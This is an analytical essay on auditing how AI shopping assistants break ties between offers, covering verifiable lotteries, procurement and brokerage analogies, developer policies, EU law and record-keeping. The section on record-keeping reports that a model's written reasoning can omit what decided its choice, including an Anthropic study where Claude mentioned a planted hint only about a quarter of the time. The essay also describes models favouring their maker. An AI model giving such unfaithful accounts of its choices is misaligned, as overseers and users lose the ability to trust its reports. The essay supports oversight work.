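A swap test can show that the model favours Alder's name when options are equally good, but not whether the cause is Alder's fee, a written instruction, or something the model unintentionally learned in training.

*Source Preference in the Wild* shows how easily the last of these can happen. Websites whose results met more of the users' requirements tended to get higher preference scores, with a correlation of 0.78 for shopping. A model may learn that a website usually has the better product, then favour it even when it doesn't.

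The researchers tested this by training three small models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with an invented website name. Before training, each name won about 50% of choices between equally good products. After training in which one name appeared on the better product in 80% of the examples, that name won 70% to 75% of ties. When it appeared on the better product in only 20%, it won 25% to 29%. The correct answers in training depended only on the products. If a developer deliberately taught a model to favour a website, its choices could look the same.

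Some of the preference also came from guesses about missing information. In one example, neither listing gave a price, and the model chose Walmart because of "typical Walmart pricing". The researchers added the same acceptable price to both listings and repeated the test with five models. The preferred website's share fell by 3 to 28 percentage points in all five, but the models still chose that website 59% to 94% of the time. An auditor can rule out such guesses by filling in every detail for both shops.

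Other evidence can make payment more or less likely as the cause. All 12 models preferred Walmart, and they came from several competing companies, so a deal with one company would not explain the pattern. The same reasoning applies when comparing a model with models from unaffiliated companies. If Alder's share of ties jumped in the week its fee began, while its offers and other assistants' choices stayed the same, payment would be a much better explanation.

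Confirming that an AI favours a party would still require the deployer's own records, such as its instructions, logs and scores. Some auditors may get more access to these in Europe. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that this designation brings obligations on independent audits and data access for researchers.

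## Tie-break rules that can be checked

How much the deployer's records can tell an auditor depends on the tie-break rule, because some rules leave much better evidence than others.

### Five rules for the same kettle

Suppose Alder and Birch tie at $40, and an inspector, such as a regulator's auditor, can see everything the deployer recorded about the purchase.

| Rule | What the inspector can check | How someone could game it |
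|---|---|---|
| Report the tie and ask the user | Both offers appeared with the same details, and the order went to the one the user chose | List one first or describe it more warmly |
| Draw lots | The draw followed the announced procedure | Repeat unwelcome draws, or enter a shop twice |
| Apply a fixed, published criterion | Applying it again gives the same shop | Pick a criterion that happens to suit the shops that pay |
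| Apply a criterion the user set beforehand | The setting is older than the request, and applying it again gives the same shop | Preselect an answer that suits the shops that pay |
| Favour the shop that pays, and say so | The payment records match what the user saw | Count more purchases as ties |

Asking the user is the only one of these rules that suits the choice between the mountain and seaside holidays, where neither option is better but they aren't equal either. For kettles, it makes users take back a decision they wanted to hand over. If the AI asks too often, people will tap whatever is at the top, and the order of the list will decide ties. A deployer could limit this by having the AI ask only about purchases above a certain price.

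With a published criterion, users don't have to trust that ties are broken randomly. But the deployer chooses the criterion knowing which shops pay, and can pick one that favors them. Alphabetical order, for example, could favor a paying shop called Alder. Sellers also adapt to the criterion, as plumbers did when they chose names like "AAA Plumbing" to come first in the phone book.

A user's own criterion could be "if it makes no difference, use the shop I bought from last time". This rule is easier to justify than the others because the reason for the choice is the user's. But most people never change a default, so if "prefer our trusted partners" is already ticked on the setup screen, the deployer has written the rule. An inspector should therefore also check how many users changed the setting. Two shops can also tie on the user's criterion, and the deployer then needs another rule.

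If the rule is to favour the payer openly, an inspector can easily check the disclosure by comparing the fee with what the screen shows. "Alder pays us $2 for this sale" describes this purchase, while "we may earn a commission" on every screen gives the user almost no information. It is harder to confirm that the payer won only in ties. Each time the deployer wrongly reports a tie when Birch was better, it gains $2 under this rule, compared with an average of $1 if it breaks ties by drawing lots.

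### What a lottery keeps out

The political theorist Peter Stone defends tossing a coin to make a decision in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011). He argues that lotteries are distinctive because of their "sanitizing effect", which keeps all reasons, good or bad, out of the decision.

A lottery keeps out all reasons, which is a drawback while good ones remain. A lottery between Birch at $39 and Alder at $40 would cost the user a dollar half the time. Once the good reasons have run out, only bad ones can influence the choice, such as a fee or a dislike of somebody's name, and a lottery removes those without losing anything useful. Stone makes a similar case about college places in The Irish Times' *Unthinkable*, preferring a lottery to handing them out for bad reasons.

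Alphabetical order doesn't depend on the fee either, but whoever adopts it can see in advance which shops will benefit. Nobody can foresee who will win a fair draw, so nobody can choose that rule to favor particular shops.

Stone's argument doesn't establish that Alder's fee is a bad reason. A deployer could say that the fees pay for a free assistant, which is good for users, so the good reasons haven't run out. The argument alone can't rebut this, because it applies only after someone has decided which reasons count.

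A random draw also works less well for near-ties. If Birch charges $40.00 and Alder $40.40, the user has a small reason to prefer Birch, but a draw picks Alder half the time and so costs the user an extra 20 cents on average. That is better for the user than always favouring Alder, which costs an extra 40 cents, but worse than always buying from Birch.

### A draw the user can check

If the deployer merely announces that a coin came up for Alder, the user has to take its word for it. Cryptographers have a standard remedy, which uses a hash function. This is a procedure that turns any text or number into a short string of characters, called its hash, that serves as a fingerprint. The same input always gives the same hash, but nobody has a practical way to find a second input with that hash. For the kettle, the draw could work like this:

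1. The deployer numbers the tied shops, with 0 for Alder and 1 for Birch, and picks a secret random number, say 48,213.
2. It sends the user's phone the numbered list and the hash of the secret number.
3. The phone replies with a number of its own, say 7.
4. The deployer adds the two numbers, which makes 48,220, and divides by the number of shops. The remainder is 0, so Alder wins.
5. The deployer reveals 48,213, and the phone checks that it has the hash from step 2.

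If the phone had sent 8, the total would have been odd and Birch would have won. The deployer can't swap its secret after seeing the 7, because the new number would have a different hash. The phone can't aim for a particular shop, because it doesn't know the secret when it replies. The draw is therefore fair as long as either side picks its number at random. (A real secret would need to be far longer. A phone could hash all the five-digit numbers in an instant and find the one that matched.)

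The numbering in step 1 matters as much as the secret. In *Taming Chance*, Elster points out that a lottery requires deciding beforehand which outcome stands for which option. If a deployer could decide after step 4 whether 0 meant Alder or Birch, it could choose the winner without tampering with the numbers.

The phone's number must also come from software that the deployer doesn't control, which is awkward if the user does everything in the deployer's app. The deployer could instead use a public source of random numbers, such as the drand network, which several organisations run together and which publishes a new number every few seconds. The deployer can fix the list and commit to using the next number. Birch could then check the draw as well, provided the deployer publishes the list.

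A dishonest deployer can still abandon draws. If Birch wins, the app can report that the checkout timed out and start again. Restarting once whenever Birch wins the first draw raises Alder's chance from 50% to 75%, and every completed draw still passes the check in step 5. To prevent this, the deployer has to record each hash it sends and keep the original draw's result when a purchase restarts.

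### Who declares the tie, and who gets a ticket

A fair draw shows only that the shops on the list had equal chances. The deployer still decides when to hold a draw. Suppose Alder's offer is better by a few cents in half of all near-ties, and Birch's is better in the other half. The deployer could award Alder the purchases where it is ahead, then call the rest ties and draw lots. Alder would win 75% of the near-ties, and an inspector who checked only the draws would find nothing wrong.

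The deployer should therefore fix the scores, the tolerance and the list of tied shops before the draw, and send a hash of them along with the hash of the secret. An inspector can then see whether it applied the same tolerance in both directions. This doesn't show that the scores were right, because the hash would still match if the deployer had ignored the dented parcels when scoring the shops.

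A seller can also improve its odds by appearing twice. If Alder opens a second shop called Elm, which sells the same kettle at the same price, the two shops together have a two-thirds chance against Birch. With ten shops in total, Alder would have a 91% chance. Allowing one ticket per owner would fix this if the deployer knew who owned each shop, but a seller can hide the connection by registering the second shop in someone else's name.

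A tolerance still affects prices when the winner is chosen by drawing lots. If every shop within 50 cents of the cheapest enters the draw, Alder can raise its price to $40.50 and stay in it. If only exact ties go to a draw, a shop that undercuts the others by one cent wins every sale, so they all have a reason to compete.

### Equal bids for US government contracts

Under US procurement law, officials draw lots only when bids tie exactly. When a federal agency buys by sealed bid, companies submit prices in secret and officials open them in public. The current text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, in *FAR Overhaul*, allows the official in charge to consider only price and the price-related factors listed in the invitation to bid, so the official can't add a criterion after seeing who bid what.

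If low bids are "equal in all respects", priority goes first to small businesses in labor surplus areas (places with high unemployment), then to other small businesses, then to everyone else. If bidders are still tied, the agency must draw lots and, if there is time, invite them to attend. At least three people must witness the drawing, and the agency must record in its file on the contract who watched and who ran the draw, with an address for each of them.

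These priorities serve someone other than the buyer, because an agency pays the same price whether a small or a large company wins a tied bid. Alder's fee also serves someone other than the buyer, but the government sets these priorities for everyone in advance, and the official who applies them earns nothing from the result. The winner must also agree in writing to perform the contract in the way that earned it the priority, so the reason for breaking the tie has to stay true after the award.

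A rewrite of the whole regulation kept this rule. The older version, *14.408-6 Equal low bids*, sets the same priorities and also requires three witnesses. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), nearly all agencies have already adopted the rewritten text. The council responsible for the regulation proposed formal rules for this part and several others on September 18, 2026, and comments were due a month later.

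Losing bidders can still dispute whether there was a tie. In a protest excerpted in Wifcon's *FAR 14.408*, Vetcorp objected when an agency used the rule to choose between equally priced quotes. Vetcorp argued that the rule covered only sealed bids, and that it was entitled to a 10% price preference as a small business in a disadvantaged area. With that preference, its price would have counted as the lowest, so there would have been no tie.

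Witnesses also can't help if the bidders have agreed to tie. If companies know that a draw will settle identical bids, they could all quote the same high price and let the draw divide the contracts among them. The regulation lets an agency cancel the invitation if the bidders colluded. A shopping assistant would need a similar safeguard, since sellers can use software to track each other's prices and match them to the cent.

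Procurement doesn't yet offer an example of how to handle ties that an AI finds. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported that, as of October 2026, no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids. The lack of a rule matters little when agencies compare only price, but much more when an AI judges the quality of long proposals.

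### Brokers who are paid for share orders

A stockbroker with a customer's order for 100 shares is in nearly the same position as the shopping assistant. The broker can send the order to any of several market makers, firms that buy and sell shares for their own profit. These firms usually match or beat the best price on the public exchanges, so their quoted prices are often tied. Some also pay the broker a small amount per share for sending them orders, a practice called payment for order flow.

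US brokers may accept these payments but owe their customers "best execution". The industry's own rules require brokers to use reasonable diligence to find the best market for the order, so that the price is as favourable as conditions allow. So in principle, a payment can influence only a choice between venues that are equally good for the customer.

When a company pays to be chosen, the customer can end up with a worse price. Market makers, the firms that fill brokers' orders, routinely improve a little on the quoted price. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Robinhood, a broker that charged no commission, took much of that improvement for itself by accepting unusually high payments in return for worse prices for its customers. The SEC said this cost them $34.1 million, even after counting the commissions they saved. Robinhood paid $65 million in 2020 to settle the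 charges, without admitting or denying them. Alder's $2 raises the same suspicion, because it might otherwise have been a discount.

Brokers must also publish quarterly routing reports under the SEC's Rule 606(a). FINRA's *NMS Equity and Option Order Routing Reports (SEC Rule 606(a) Reports)* explains that these cover orders for which the customer didn't choose the venue. Terms.law's *Understanding Payment for Order Flow* lists their main contents: the percentage of orders sent to each venue, the net payment per share, and any aspects of the broker's relationship with the venue that may affect routing. The SEC proposed much of this detail in *Disclosure of Order Handling Information* (2016) and adopted the changes in 2018. Customers can also ask where their own orders went during the previous six months.

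A similar report for a shopping assistant might show that 64% of kettle orders went to Alder, which paid $2 per order, and 36% to Birch, which paid nothing. An auditor then wouldn't have to guess who pays. But the auditor still couldn't tell whether Alder won because of the fee or because it was often cheaper, since neither this imaginary report nor the real ones include the number of choices that were ties.

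A broker can also remove its financial reason to prefer one market maker to another. TradeStation's *Important Documents & Information* states that all its market makers must pay the same rate, so the size of the payment doesn't affect where its orders go. Outsiders can check that claim against the payments listed in the reports.

The European Union has banned the payments instead. The ban, reproduced on the website of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, prohibits brokers from taking any fee, commission or other benefit for sending clients' orders to a particular venue. It covers retail clients and those who have asked to be treated as professionals. A payment can break the rule even if the client lost nothing. A discount on a venue's fees is allowed only if it is part of a public, approved price list and goes entirely to the client.

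Germany was the only member state to use a temporary exemption, which ended on June 30, 2026, according to Finance Magnates' *Trade Republic Rebuilds Trade Execution as EU Payment-for-Order-Flow Ban Takes Hold*. Three weeks later, the German regulator, BaFin, published guidance on what it would treat as evasion. Simmons & Simmons' *PFOF Ban* (2026) describes three arrangements that BaFin rejects, each of which a shopping assistant could copy:

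- The venue pays the client, who passes the money on to the broker. A deployer could credit Alder's $2 to the user and collect it again as a service charge.
- Another firm stands between the client and the broker that takes the payment. A deployer could have a separate company place its orders and receive the fee.
- A venue that belongs to the same group as the broker charges inflated fees. A deployer's sister company could charge Alder too much for processing the payment.

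BaFin judges an arrangement by its economic effect, not its label. So, as Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt explain in *Germany's PFOF ban is now fully in force*, BaFin compares fees within a group with market rates and costs. The ban on payment for order flow applies even when clients choose the venue themselves and the payment therefore can't have influenced the broker's choice.

Brokers may still execute orders themselves and profit from the trade. The title of A&O Shearman's *PFOF is gone, the conflict of interest isn't* fairly summarizes the objection. Similarly, a deployer that could no longer take Alder's fee might open its own kettle shop and then have more to gain from each tie. BaFin expects brokers that rely on a single venue to show that the venue can deliver the best results for clients.

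The EU has also abolished its regular reports on execution quality, as Finance Magnates' *MiFID II Review Takes Effect* notes. Outsiders in Europe therefore get less information from brokers than outsiders in the US do, but an inspector's task is simpler in Europe because finding the payment is enough, without working out whether it changed where an order went.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

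Developers' documents on model behaviour address the developers' own interests more clearly than those of other parties. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should consider legal, financial and reputational harm that its conduct might do to the company, but should otherwise give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs, advises or helps people.

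Read literally, Anthropic's rule against giving weight to its own revenue covers ties. If Anthropic's product and a rival's suit the user equally well, using Anthropic's revenue to choose between them still gives that revenue some weight. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out the equivalent choice, because it bars the assistant from adopting OpenAI's revenue as a goal. But neither text specifies how the model should choose instead, and a model can favour its maker without weighing anyone's revenue. Anthropic's models recommended Claude far more often than other companies' models did, and it is hard to say whether that breaks the rule or only reflects what the models learned about themselves.

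Alder's fee is harder to rule out under either document. Anthropic tells Claude to follow a deployer's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, as long as they don't turn Claude against the user's basic interests. The instruction "Where price and delivery are equal, buy from Alder" would probably meet that standard, since commercial partnerships are ordinary and the user gets the same kettle. The Model Spec's rule concerns goals that the assistant adopts by itself, so it doesn't prevent a deployer from supplying one.

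Both documents protect users more when users ask questions. The constitution forbids creating false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. The Model Spec lets the assistant keep a deployer's instructions confidential but forbids lying about them. A user who asks "Did anyone pay for this choice?" should therefore get either the truth or a refusal to say, but very few people will think to ask.

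Either company could close most of the gap with one sentence, for example that when options are equally good for the user, the model must not choose between them based on who profits unless the user has agreed. An outsider could test whether a model follows this rule by changing only who pays in its instructions and checking whether its choices change. The rule would not cover a shopping list that the deployer's other software had sorted by fee before the model saw it.

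### EU rules on rankings and paid placement

EU law has two sets of rules on disclosing how a ranking works, one mainly for the benefit of sellers and one for consumers.

A 2019 regulation on platforms and the businesses that use them requires online marketplaces to tell sellers, in their terms, which main parameters determine ranking and why some matter more than others. Search engines must publish similar information. If sellers can pay to influence their position, directly or indirectly, the description must cover this and its effects. Platforms must also describe any special treatment of their own products, but they don't have to reveal their algorithms.

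Consumer law also requires marketplaces to give shoppers general information about the main ranking parameters, somewhere easy to reach from the page of offers. Since May 2022, it has required traders that provide search results to clearly disclose paid advertisements and payments made specifically for a higher ranking.

A tie-break rule could escape the duties that concern "main parameters", because a deployer can argue that price, delivery and returns are the main ones and that a factor used only when those are equal is minor. Yet that factor may decide most sales of identical kettles. The ban on undisclosed payments, however, covers any payment made specifically for a higher ranking, even one that only moves a shop ahead of an equal rival.

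The 2019 directive that introduced this ban has recitals that guide its interpretation, and they mention higher commissions as a possible form of indirect payment. If Alder pays $2 a sale in return for winning ties, that looks like a payment the deployer must disclose, whereas an ordinary listing fee that is the same for every shop does not. Instant Checkout would have been a difficult case because merchants paid for a service that was useful in itself and also counted in the ranking.

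In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing most of the 2019 regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law, arguing that newer laws cover much of the same ground. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree. Repeal would leave the consumer rules in place, so a shopper would still be entitled to know about Alder's payment, but Birch would lose its clearest right to learn how the ranking works. The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law, which could clarify how the existing rules apply to assistants.

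The Digital Services Act adds duties for the largest services, including that a very large search engine that carries advertisements must keep a public archive of them and of who paid. Those duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, so for ChatGPT they should start around the end of 2026. The archive might not include Alder's commission, because the Act defines an advertisement as information that someone pays to promote, and a payment for each completed order doesn't obviously fit.

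### Keeping records when the model keeps no scores

An ordinary ranking program gives each offer a number. If its log shows Alder and Birch at 0.82 each, followed by the rule used to pick Alder, an inspector can see the tie and how it was broken. A language model reads the two offers as text and produces the word "Alder", and its log need not include a rating for Birch. Saving the model's probability for each possible next word wouldn't help much, because those probabilities don't measure how well a shop suits the user.

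The model's written reasoning is easier to read but may leave out what determined its choice. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model since replaced, mentioned a planted hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it used one. A shopping model could likewise write that Alder "has a good reputation" when it chose Alder because of the order of the list.

A deployer can avoid much of this problem by not letting the model make the final choice. The model could read the shops' pages and fill in a table with each offer's price, delivery date and returns policy. An ordinary program would then compare the entries and apply the tie-break rule. For one kettle, the record might look like this:

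| What the deployer records | Entry for this purchase |
|---|---|
| Request, saved before the search | This model of kettle, delivery by Thursday, returns for at least 14 days |
| Tolerance, saved before the search | None: exact ties only |
| Offers found | Saved copies of Alder's and Birch's pages, and of a third shop's, which had sold out |
| Comparison | Both $40, both Thursday, both 14 days |
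| Tie-break | Draw between Alder and Birch, with both numbers, the hash and the result |
| Fees, added later from a separate system | Alder $2, Birch nothing |
| Software | Model version and full instructions |

This is a little like the written justification that the 2020 pension rule required for a tie, except that software can produce it for every purchase at almost no cost. Saving the request and tolerance first prevents the deployer from adjusting them to suit the result. Keeping the fees in a separate system until the comparison is finished prevents them from affecting it. Recording the shops that dropped out lets an inspector see whether Birch ever reached the comparison.

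The table works less well for holidays, because much of what matters about them won't fit into columns. The deployer could then save everything the model received, so that an inspector can repeat the choice with the names hidden and the list reordered. The inspector can't do this if the deployer has deleted that version of the model or the saved pages.

Detailed records of what people buy are sensitive, and keeping them all for years would create a larger risk to users than the one it reduces. A deployer could keep full records for a random sample of purchases and only hashes for the rest, as long as it chooses the sample after the purchases are made, so that it can't treat the sampled orders differently.

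It could also write false entries from the start. Adding each entry's hash to the next one reveals later changes, but not whether the original entry was true. To check that, the inspector needs someone else's records. Birch knows what it charged that morning and whether it had the kettle in stock, so it can at least check the part of the log that describes its own offer.
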